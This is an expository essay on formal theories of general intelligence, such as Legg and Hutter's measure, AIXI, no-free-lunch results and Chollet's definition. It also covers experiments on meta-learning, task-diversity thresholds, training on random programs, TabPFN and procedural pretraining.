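An environment can be anything an agent acts in, such as a game, a maze or a series of numbers to predict. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. "One" is the best guess for fair coins, but if the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can notice this and change its guess.

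An agent's value in one environment is its expected total reward:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They considered discounting later rewards by a constant factor, as DreamerV3 does, but a factor of 0.95 stops an agent from planning more than about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

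Universal intelligence, written $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon), adds up these values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all environments whose rewards stay within the limit and that a computer could simulate with unlimited time and memory. They may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. (Strictly, the program has to print the environment's number in a list of all computable environments.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

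In Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

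Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Agent C gets full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while Agent D gets nothing in the simplest one and full reward in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Agent C's value | Agent D's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
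| Universal intelligence | | 0.125 | about 0.032 |

D succeeds in twice as many environments, but C scores almost four times as high. An agent that earned only 26% of the reward in the 3-bit environment, and nothing anywhere else, would still beat D. The 10-bit environment contributes only about 3% of D's score. Universal intelligence is therefore very different from breadth. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters of text, has a weight of about one in $10^{301}$. Long programs are far more numerous than short ones, so complex environments do contribute to the score as a group, but the weights of all environments together can't exceed 1.

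With infinitely many environments, the weighting still penalises most specialists. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. It scores lower than an agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation, because the table helps a little in many environments. An agent whose table covers the last two turns scores higher still, because it can also succeed in an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the one before. Looking ahead helps in another of their environments, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none but leads to a ride down that gives sixteen times the reward of a turn spent resting. An agent that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom.

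The formula has no separate term for adaptation, but it still rewards adaptation because the agent isn't told which environment it is in, and any reward it misses while finding out lowers its score. In the terms used earlier, the formula is the average objective with a very wide task distribution.

Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no agent with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect score. But the formula can also rank imperfect agents, and it gives complex environments so little weight that failing in most of them lowers an agent's score only slightly.

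### AIXI

AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined before the measure existed, gets the highest possible score. It starts with $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its degree of belief in each environment $\mu$. After every turn, it multiplies each belief by the probability of what just happened under that environment. It then considers every possible future, weighted by these beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

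For example, AIXI initially gives the 3-bit environment four times the weight of the 5-bit one. Suppose the first few observations had a probability of 0.1 in the 3-bit environment and 0.8 in the 5-bit one. The new weights are $0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.0125$ and $0.03125 \times 0.8 = 0.025$, so the 5-bit environment now has twice the weight of the 3-bit one. AIXI needs no training beforehand, because all its learning happens through this reweighting during the task.

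No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. To find $K$, a computer would have to check every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them, so the computer can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the right answer. It can therefore find short programs but can't, in general, confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Hutter add that even if $K$ were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

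Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score on a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Their proof uses an agent that stores AIXI's actions for the first $k$ turns in a table and acts arbitrarily after that. If $k$ is large enough, the remaining rewards barely affect the score. Filling in the table requires knowing AIXI's actions, so the proof shows that a good program exists but gives no way to find it.

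Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) also look for an approximation, since a test can't use the exact measure.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most the length of an interpreter. This is fairly harmless for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors for a predictor based on the same weights.

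But changing a program's length by a constant number of bits changes its environment's weight by a constant factor, and this can reverse a ranking. On another machine, the shortest programs for the three environments above might be 10, 5 and 3 bits long instead of 3, 5 and 10. Agent C would then score 0.001 and Agent D 0.156. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

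Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. An AIXI agent that uses this machine starts out almost certain that any departure would be disastrous, so it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never gets evidence that this is wrong, because an agent that follows the policy can't distinguish this environment from a normal one.

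With this machine as the standard, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A similar construction with a worse policy produces an AIXI that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. The rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs if AIXI is to obey the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001.

Predictors avoid this trap because they see the right answer whatever they guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. More exploration would help AIXI, but Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad choice of weights, which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

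The rigged machines are obviously unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short interpreter to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

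### No free lunch

One might try to avoid favouring any machine by giving all problems equal weight. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens then. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for some inputs, and two inputs remain, each with a label of 0 or 1. If every labelling is possible, four continuations fit the training data equally well:

| Correct labels for the unseen inputs | Accuracy of guessing 0, 0 | Accuracy of guessing 0, 1 |
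|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged equally over all two-label problems, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right, however it uses the training data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the result with functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. We observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and have to predict where 0 goes. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them give each possible answer. The observations alone therefore give no reason to prefer the straight line, which maps every number to itself, even though 0 seems the natural answer. For example, the function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with results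 wrapping around to 0 after 18, also fits the observations but sends 0 to 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to the practice objective. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, a system can't learn from earlier tasks what later ones tend to be like. They compare this to evolution in an infinite population where each creature's genes fix an answer to every input, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. After three days of selection, all the survivors give the right answers to the first three inputs. But if the initial population contained every possible function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gets the fourth input right, the same as by chance. Meta-learning therefore needs an initial preference for some tasks over others, which it can then sharpen.

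An algorithm has to fit its target problems, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, but those problems can span a broad range. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure doesn't weight environments equally. Nor does it apply to any training set that contains more structure than noise.

### Real problems and simple functions

Giving every possible problem equal weight amounts to assuming that almost every problem is noise. Fewer than one binary string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, so a labelling drawn at random almost certainly has no pattern worth learning. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data, by contrast, tend to have simple patterns, and that neural networks favour such patterns.

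A test of the claim about data used trained networks to compress the labels in collections of photographs and tables. The better a network predicts the labels, the fewer bits are needed to correct its errors. Most sets of labels shrank well below their original size, even counting the bits needed for the network itself, whereas random labels would not have shrunk.

They then gave tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, to small networks designed for images. Each column of a table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship and the design had nothing to exploit. The networks still predicted well on new rows. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error rate:

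$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R(h)$ is the error rate of the trained network $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ its error rate on the training data, $K(h)$ the length of its shortest description in bits, $n$ the number of training examples, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ at 1%, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits will have an error rate on new data at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits the margin is a useless 83 points. The bound came close to the actual error rates on most of the tables. But it applies only when the new data come from the same source as the training data, so it offers no guarantee for an unfamiliar kind of task.

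Language models also favoured simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced repetitive strings far more often than chance would. These are old models and very simple patterns, and a preference for repetition is much narrower than a preference for every short program. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't carry out many simple algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

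Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the idea that each problem needs an expert to pick a suitable learner. A developer could automatically try 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keep the best. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) builds on their findings to recommend that general-purpose learners allow a very flexible range of functions and favour those with short descriptions.

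In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to this use of simplicity. Classical theorems show that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem does the same for the simplicity of an individual model, and that using the word "simplicity" for both obscures this difference. As stated, this seems too strong, because the bound above does apply to individual networks. However, the bound holds for any description language the researcher fixes before seeing the data. In a strange enough language, the function that sends 0 to 9 has a shorter description than the straight line, and the bound still holds.

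*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor is biased towards simplicity in some sense, so identifying a network's bias only begins to explain its success. The explanation also requires real problems to be simple in the same sense as the functions networks are biased towards. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are decent evidence of this for labels and number sequences, but they didn't test agents that have to act in unfamiliar games.

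Ebtekar and colleagues offer a different answer to the problem of language. They accept that every learner needs a starting preference, and propose favouring programs that are short given all the information the learner can already reach. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command to download it is short for anyone with internet access. The learner can also look up a more convenient programming language, so the choice of reference machine matters much less. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can beat one with this preference by a substantial margin only if its code contains extra information about the data.

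Their ideal predictor is incomputable, like AIXI, and they regard the evidence that current networks approximate it as preliminary. The proof also covers only sequence prediction, where the learner sees every correct answer, so it doesn't solve Leike and Hutter's problem of an agent that avoids exploring because it expects bad results.

### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's measure gives credit for performance regardless of how the agent achieves it. They accept that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Chollet's 2019 definition gives such a table almost no credit. Goldfeder and colleagues quote it as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalise. In simplified form, without his averaging over possible courses of training,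 the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\, w_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks under consideration, and $w_T$ is the value placed on reaching a chosen level of skill at task $T$. $GD_T$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that the training examples don't reveal. $P_T$ is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution the system had before it started. $E_T$ is experience, the amount of relevant new information the system receives while learning. Chollet defines $GD_T$, $P_T$ and $E_T$ through the lengths of shortest programs.

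Suppose a novice and a veteran reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The novice had prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is $0.6/0.3 = 2$. The veteran needed experience of only 0.1 but had prior knowledge of 0.5, so its efficiency is $0.6/0.6 = 1$. The practice objective would favour the veteran if practice were short.

A developer can't use this formula directly as a training loss. Shortest programs are incomputable, and estimating them for a task would require a good solution to the task, which the developer usually lacks. The formula also scores an entire course of learning, and a system that never reaches the chosen level of skill scores zero. Early in training there may therefore be no signal to follow, as in Clune's example of giving IQ tests to bacteria.

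Another problem is that prior knowledge is in the denominator, so a system could raise its score by forgetting something useful, provided it could relearn the skill from less information than it had discarded. Discounting prior knowledge makes sense when comparing two learners, but developers generally want to keep it in a product. Chollet's own practical test, the ARC series of puzzles, tries to limit the prior knowledge a solver needs instead of calculating the formula.

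The definition also leaves the scope and the task values to whoever applies it.

### Choosing a task distribution

None of these theories removes the need to choose tasks. Equal weights on all problems give every learner the same average score, and the universal weights are incomputable and depend on a machine that somebody has to pick. The regret objective fails in a similar way if its set of tasks contains every labelling, because random guessing then minimises the largest regret. In the example with two unseen labels, any definite guess gets both labels wrong on one labelling, where another guess would get both right, so its largest regret is 100 points. Tossing a coin for each label gives an expected accuracy of 50% on every labelling, so its largest regret is 50 points, the lowest possible.

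Formal theory doesn't rule out a single system that does well on every problem people care about, because those problems are a tiny and unusually orderly subset of all possible problems. It also doesn't favour a generality objective over ordinary training on varied data. Both approaches depend on an initial bias and a choice of tasks, and the theorems don't determine which choice works better with a real network and a limited budget.

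In practice, a developer who writes a program to generate games is choosing something like a reference machine. If the language has ready-made commands for walls and keys, puzzles about walls and keys take little code and come up often. Bargaining games may take so much code that they never come up. Researchers have come closer to the universal weighting by training networks on the output of random programs, but they still have to choose a language and a limit on running time.

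How much the choice matters depends partly on how training probabilities compare with those in use. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the distribution of tasks in use, and $r_T$ the agent's regret on task $T$. If no task is more than $c$ times as probable in use as in training, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim q}[\,r_T\,] \le c \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p}[\,r_T\,]$$

An agent with an average regret of one point in training could therefore have an average regret as high as 50 points in use if $c$ is 50. That would happen if all its failures were on tasks fifty times as common in use as in training. If a task has zero probability in training, no value of $c$ is large enough and the guarantee does not apply. The agent may still do well on that task, but that depends on what the network happened to learn from the other tasks.

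## Experiments on synthetic task families

With a synthetic task family, researchers can count the training tasks and sometimes calculate the best score any method could achieve. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) points out that researchers often can't tell how much of a language model's test was already in its pretraining data, a problem that synthetic families avoid. However, the test tasks usually come from the same formula as the training tasks, so a good score is weak evidence that a method will work on other kinds of problems.

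### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, turned the practice objective into a training procedure, MAML. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The software draws a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task $T$, it copies the shared starting weights $\theta$ and trains the copy briefly on $K$ examples. With a single step of training, this inner update is $\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_T(\theta)$, where $L_T$ is the error on the task, $\nabla L_T$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step.
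3. It tests each trained copy on new examples from the same task.
4. It adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error on those tests. This outer update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_T L_T(\theta'_T)$, with $\beta$ as its step size.

Suppose a network with a single weight $\theta$ is trained on two tasks, with errors of $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-10)^2$. Ordinary training settles on $\theta = 8$, which minimizes the sum of the errors. With an inner step size of 0.1, MAML settles on $\theta = 2$.

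| Starting weight | Total error before practice | Total error after one inner update on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

The error curve is steeper for the second task, so one inner update covers 80% of the distance to its solution, compared with 20% for the first. MAML therefore starts close to the solution of the first task and relies on practice to reach the solution of the second. Its starting point is much worse before practice but much better afterwards.

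Finn and colleagues' simplest experiment used sine waves with random heights and horizontal shifts. A small network was given a few points on a new wave and had to predict the rest. After MAML training, it could do this from five points. Even when all the points were on one half of the range, it could predict the wave on the other half, so it had learned that the curves repeat. A second network, trained on the same waves in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the same points, failed. Nothing in its input during training had identified the wave, so the best it could learn to do was predict the average of all the waves.

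MAML was also tested on photographs, with 64 classes for training and 24 others for testing. Given one labelled example of each of five new classes, MAML's network classified 48.7% of new images correctly, against 28.9% for fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network and 20% for guessing. But fine-tuning was a weak baseline, since matching each image to the most similar labelled example scored 41.1%. On simulated robots that had to run at a new speed or in a new direction, MAML needed only two or three updates to do well, while ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

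These results support the prediction that a network scored after practice learns new tasks faster. They don't show whether the advantage would shrink with more varied tasks, because each experiment used only one kind of task.

### Learning in context

In-context meta-training removes the handicap of the ordinary network in the sine-wave experiment by putting the examples into the network's input. It works as follows:

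1. The software draws a task and a series of examples from it.
2. The network reads the series in order and predicts each answer from the question and all the earlier examples.
3. The software adds up the errors over the whole series and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.
4. It repeats this with another series, usually from a different task.

The weights stay fixed at test time. The tenth prediction counts as much as the first, so a network that uses the first nine examples well has a lower training error. Researchers have trained agents in simulated worlds in the same way, with observations, actions and rewards in place of questions and answers.

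Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that, in theory, a perfectly trained network would treat the training distribution as its initial beliefs about which task it faces, then revise them after each example, much as AIXI revises its beliefs about environments. If the training set held only 64 tasks, the network would behave as if no others existed. If so, a network trained on a finite list of tasks should not be able to learn a task outside the list, even one from the same family.

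### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. Each example gives the network eight inputs, $x$, and an answer

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

which means multiplying each input by the matching hidden number, adding up the results and adding some noise. The network sees up to 16 examples. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of training tasks, $M$, from a bell curve, and drew new tasks from the same curve for the test.

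They compared the network with two methods whose behaviour they could calculate. One, the memoriser, considers only the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No method can do better on the training tasks. The other, ridge regression, allows any hidden numbers and chooses those that minimise

$$\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 |w|^2$$

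where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The second term favours small numbers. Ridge regression is the best possible method for new tasks from the bell curve.

For example, suppose there is only one hidden number, $w$, and the training tasks had $w = 1$ and $w = 3$. In a new task with $w = 5$, an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. The memoriser estimates 3, because 3 fits better than 1, and its estimate would stay at 3 with more examples. Ridge regression estimates 4.76 after these two examples and gets closer to 5 with more.

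The main network was a transformer with 8 layers that represented each position in the input with 128 numbers. It trained on 128 million series of examples, regardless of how many tasks they came from. With up to about 64 training tasks, like the memoriser, it did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to outperform the memoriser on new tasks, and by 32,768 it was about as good as ridge regression.

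Raventós and colleagues then gave the network two or four times as many examples from the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks ($2^{14}$), the extra examples made it more like the memoriser and worse on new tasks. With more than about 32,000 ($2^{15}$), it became more like ridge regression, so they place the threshold between these two numbers. A smaller network, with 4 layers and 64 numbers per position, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for four times as long did not change this.

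This matches the prediction that enough diversity stops a network from memorising, though the reason differs somewhat from the one supporters of scale give. Above the threshold, the memoriser still has a lower error on the training tasks than the network. The network generalises because it does not fully minimise its training objective. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process discourages memorising. Explicitly penalising large weights lowered the threshold, but it also made the predictions worse.

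Larger networks may need more tasks to reach this point. The small network's threshold rose when it was given more layers or used more numbers to represent each position, presumably because both changes made memorising easier. Using more numbers per position had no effect in the main network. The result for harder problems is more encouraging, because the threshold rose only from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with 8 hidden numbers to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32, while the number of tasks needed for even coverage of the possibilities grows exponentially.

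The new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their hidden numbers, so the network never faced a different kind of problem, such as fitting a curve. Its training also rewarded learning from examples, so the study doesn't show that flexibility can emerge without being rewarded. It is unclear how to apply the threshold to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

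### Learning from one dataset to another

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar transition in image classification, using test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels with a random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled a 7. The pixels no longer formed a recognisable picture, but images of the same digit still resembled one another. A transformer read up to 99 labelled images and classified the next one. By default, it had 4 layers and used 256 numbers to represent each position.

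When trained on few tasks, the network memorised all of them and did no better at the end of a series of examples than at the beginning. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from, which didn't help on new tasks. With about 8,192 or more, it learned new tasks from their examples. At about 6,000 tasks, near the transition, some training runs ended in memorising and others in learning, depending on the random start. Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time. Making the classifier larger let it memorise more tasks, but it never generalised to new ones.

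They then took networks trained only on versions of MNIST and tested them on other image datasets. The table shows accuracy on the hundredth image, where guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | MNIST digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch on the 99 examples | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
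| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| In-context transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| In-context network with built-in symmetries | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

The transformer had learned a general learning method that worked on clothing and Japanese characters, neither of which was in its training data. In a separate test, a transformer trained on 34 million versions of MNIST learned to classify clothing as well as one trained on clothing. On colour photographs and house numbers, however, every method's accuracy was close to chance. A learner that assumes nothing about how pixels fit together needs far more than 99 examples to learn to classify photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network pretrained on photographs, accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45%. The general learning method was much less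 useful on these images without knowledge of the subject.

MAML also trains networks to perform well after practice, yet on digits it did worse than training from scratch. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML works mainly by reusing features, and random mixing leaves few to reuse. An objective that rewards adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee a good learner. The kind of network also matters. Across several designs, the amount of memory available during a series predicted performance better than the number of weights.

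More tasks also made training harder. The error barely fell for around 35,000 steps, then dropped sharply. This plateau lasted longer with more tasks, and some networks were still on it when training ended. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same labels in a fixed share of the training data, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. This supports Clune's view that the choice and order of tasks matter during training, even though the researchers made this change by hand.

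### Training on random programs

Random programs can generate a much wider family of tasks. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used them to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. This ideal method of prediction weights every program by its length, much as universal intelligence weights environments. The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained the networks to predict each next symbol of this output, over 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each.

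Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the probabilities of the instructions so that "interesting" programs came up 137 times as often. They proved that, as long as every program can still occur, almost any such change has the same effect as choosing a different reference machine and so keeps the family universal. Universality therefore puts almost no limit on which tasks are common.

The networks predicted the output of new random programs fairly well, and larger networks did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested them, without further training, on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They report only "a small increase in accuracy" for transformers. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, transferred best to sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the few before it. But both tests compared the networks with a predictor that gives every symbol equal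 probability, which a network could beat just by favoring symbols that recur. The tests didn't include networks trained on a narrower family, so they can't show whether the breadth of the programs caused the improvement.

In another experiment, the transformers trained directly on sequences of this probabilistic type matched the best possible predictor. They failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, where the LSTMs performed best. The training error did not reveal this failure, just as it would not reveal that a network able to add six-digit numbers cannot add seven-digit ones.

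Li and Teng show how large such hidden failures can be. Suppose the data consist of 0s and 1s, and one training sequence in a million begins in a certain way. A network could replace its next 10,000 predictions after that beginning with coin tosses, and its expected error on a whole sequence would rise by at most 0.01 bits. On a task that always begins this way, it would fail for 10,000 symbols in a row. Such a failure barely changes the average error over the training distribution, which may explain why networks score well on broad benchmarks but fail on rare tasks. As with regret, the error can grow when rare tasks become more common in use. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate extra data for the important ones.

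*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes to Sterkenburg the stronger objection that no computable approximation can have any of the properties that make Solomonoff induction optimal. If so, a network might still predict well, but only because its training programs closely match the tasks people care about.

### Synthetic tables and real data

TabPFN, the strongest practical example of synthetic training, predicts one column of a table from the others. In a hospital's records, for instance, each row might be a patient, and the column to predict might show whether the patient recovered. Data scientists normally train and tune a separate model for each table, often gradient-boosted trees, a collection of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. TabPFN instead uses the rows with known answers as examples and predicts the missing answers immediately,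 without changing its weights.

A program generates the network's training tables by drawing random cause-and-effect relations between columns, filling in the rows and adding noise. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of tables at about 130 million. For each one, the network has to predict the answers for some rows from the answers for the others, so this is in-context meta-training with tables as tasks. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains that the transformer alternates between comparing the columns within a row and comparing the rows within a column. Its predictions therefore don't depend on the order of the rows or columns.

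The first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 numerical columns, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The second version, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025), could handle 10,000 rows, as well as categorical data and missing values. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report on a later version, describes the second version as the first network of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

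Other comparisons are more mixed. *TabArena* (2025), a large benchmark comparison by Erickson and colleagues, found that pretrained networks excelled on the smaller datasets but boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. The benchmark has 51 datasets, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). By 2026, *TabICLv2* reported that TabPFN's second version and a similar network, TabICL, had "dethroned" boosted trees at the top of the benchmarks, although the paper was also promoting its own network of this kind. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for pretrained networks over the older methods.

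Large tables are still a problem. TabPFN compares every row with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rows, as *Tydra* (2026) notes. Ten times as many rows take about a hundred times as much computation. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, recommends version 2.6 for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns and has not tested it beyond that. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* left TabPFN out of one antibody task because the task had 813,878 training rows. Changes to the design can help, and *Shaping the Prior* (2026) reports that TabICL has reached 500,000 rows.

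A network that had never seen a real table beat models trained and tuned on the table being tested, at least when the table was small. This counts against the claim that specialists always win. The network probably won because a few hundred rows are too few for a specialist to learn from, and training on millions of other tables makes up for this. If so, the specialist's disadvantage should shrink as its table grows. Version 2.6 trained only on synthetic tables, so its success can't come from having seen the test data.

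TabPFN has therefore succeeded outside its synthetic family in the sense that real tables don't come from its generator. But its developers designed the generator to imitate real tables, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) states that such a network works on a real table "to the extent that this table resembles" the synthetic ones. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) proposes measuring this resemblance by checking whether each benchmark table has a close synthetic neighbour. If most do, TabPFN's success is closer to that of Raventós and colleagues' network on new regression problems than it first appears. TabArena's tasks also draw the training and test rows from the same source, so they don't test whether the network still works when conditions change.

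The design of the generator matters a great deal. The review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the diversity of real tables. *Mitra* (2025) found that diversity alone was too vague a guide for choosing which generators to combine. A useful generator also had to produce good performance on real tables when used alone, and its tables had to be hard to predict for networks trained on the other generators. The first requirement means that real data still influences training through the choice of generator. It is hard to tell how much of TabPFN's progress came from better generators because, as *Shaping the Prior* points out, the second version changed the generator and the network design at the same time.

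Synthetic tables aren't essential, either. The *TabICLv2* preprint (2026) cites one project in which training on real tables was competitive and another in which further training on real tables improved the second version of TabPFN. A large supply of relevant tables seems to be what matters, and synthetic ones are easier to get.

### Procedural data for language models

Text is harder to imitate than tables, so researchers have tried training models on abstract exercises before ordinary language training. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, an early and small language model, first on sequences produced by simple algorithms and then on either Wikipedia text or Java code. The exercises improved its predictions on both, compared with training on the text or code alone. Exercises based on sets and unions helped with both, while sorting helped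 only with text. A small amount of the algorithmic data was enough, and it reduced the total data the model needed.

The exercises contained no words, so the model must have learned something useful well beyond them. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists similar findings from other groups. Artificial languages and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) have helped language models, and formal languages have improved networks that process images. The training data therefore don't have to resemble the final task closely. But even very simple operations on sequences provide part of the benefit of pretraining on natural language, so the effect may come more from basic skills, such as copying and keeping track of symbols, than from any general ability to solve problems.

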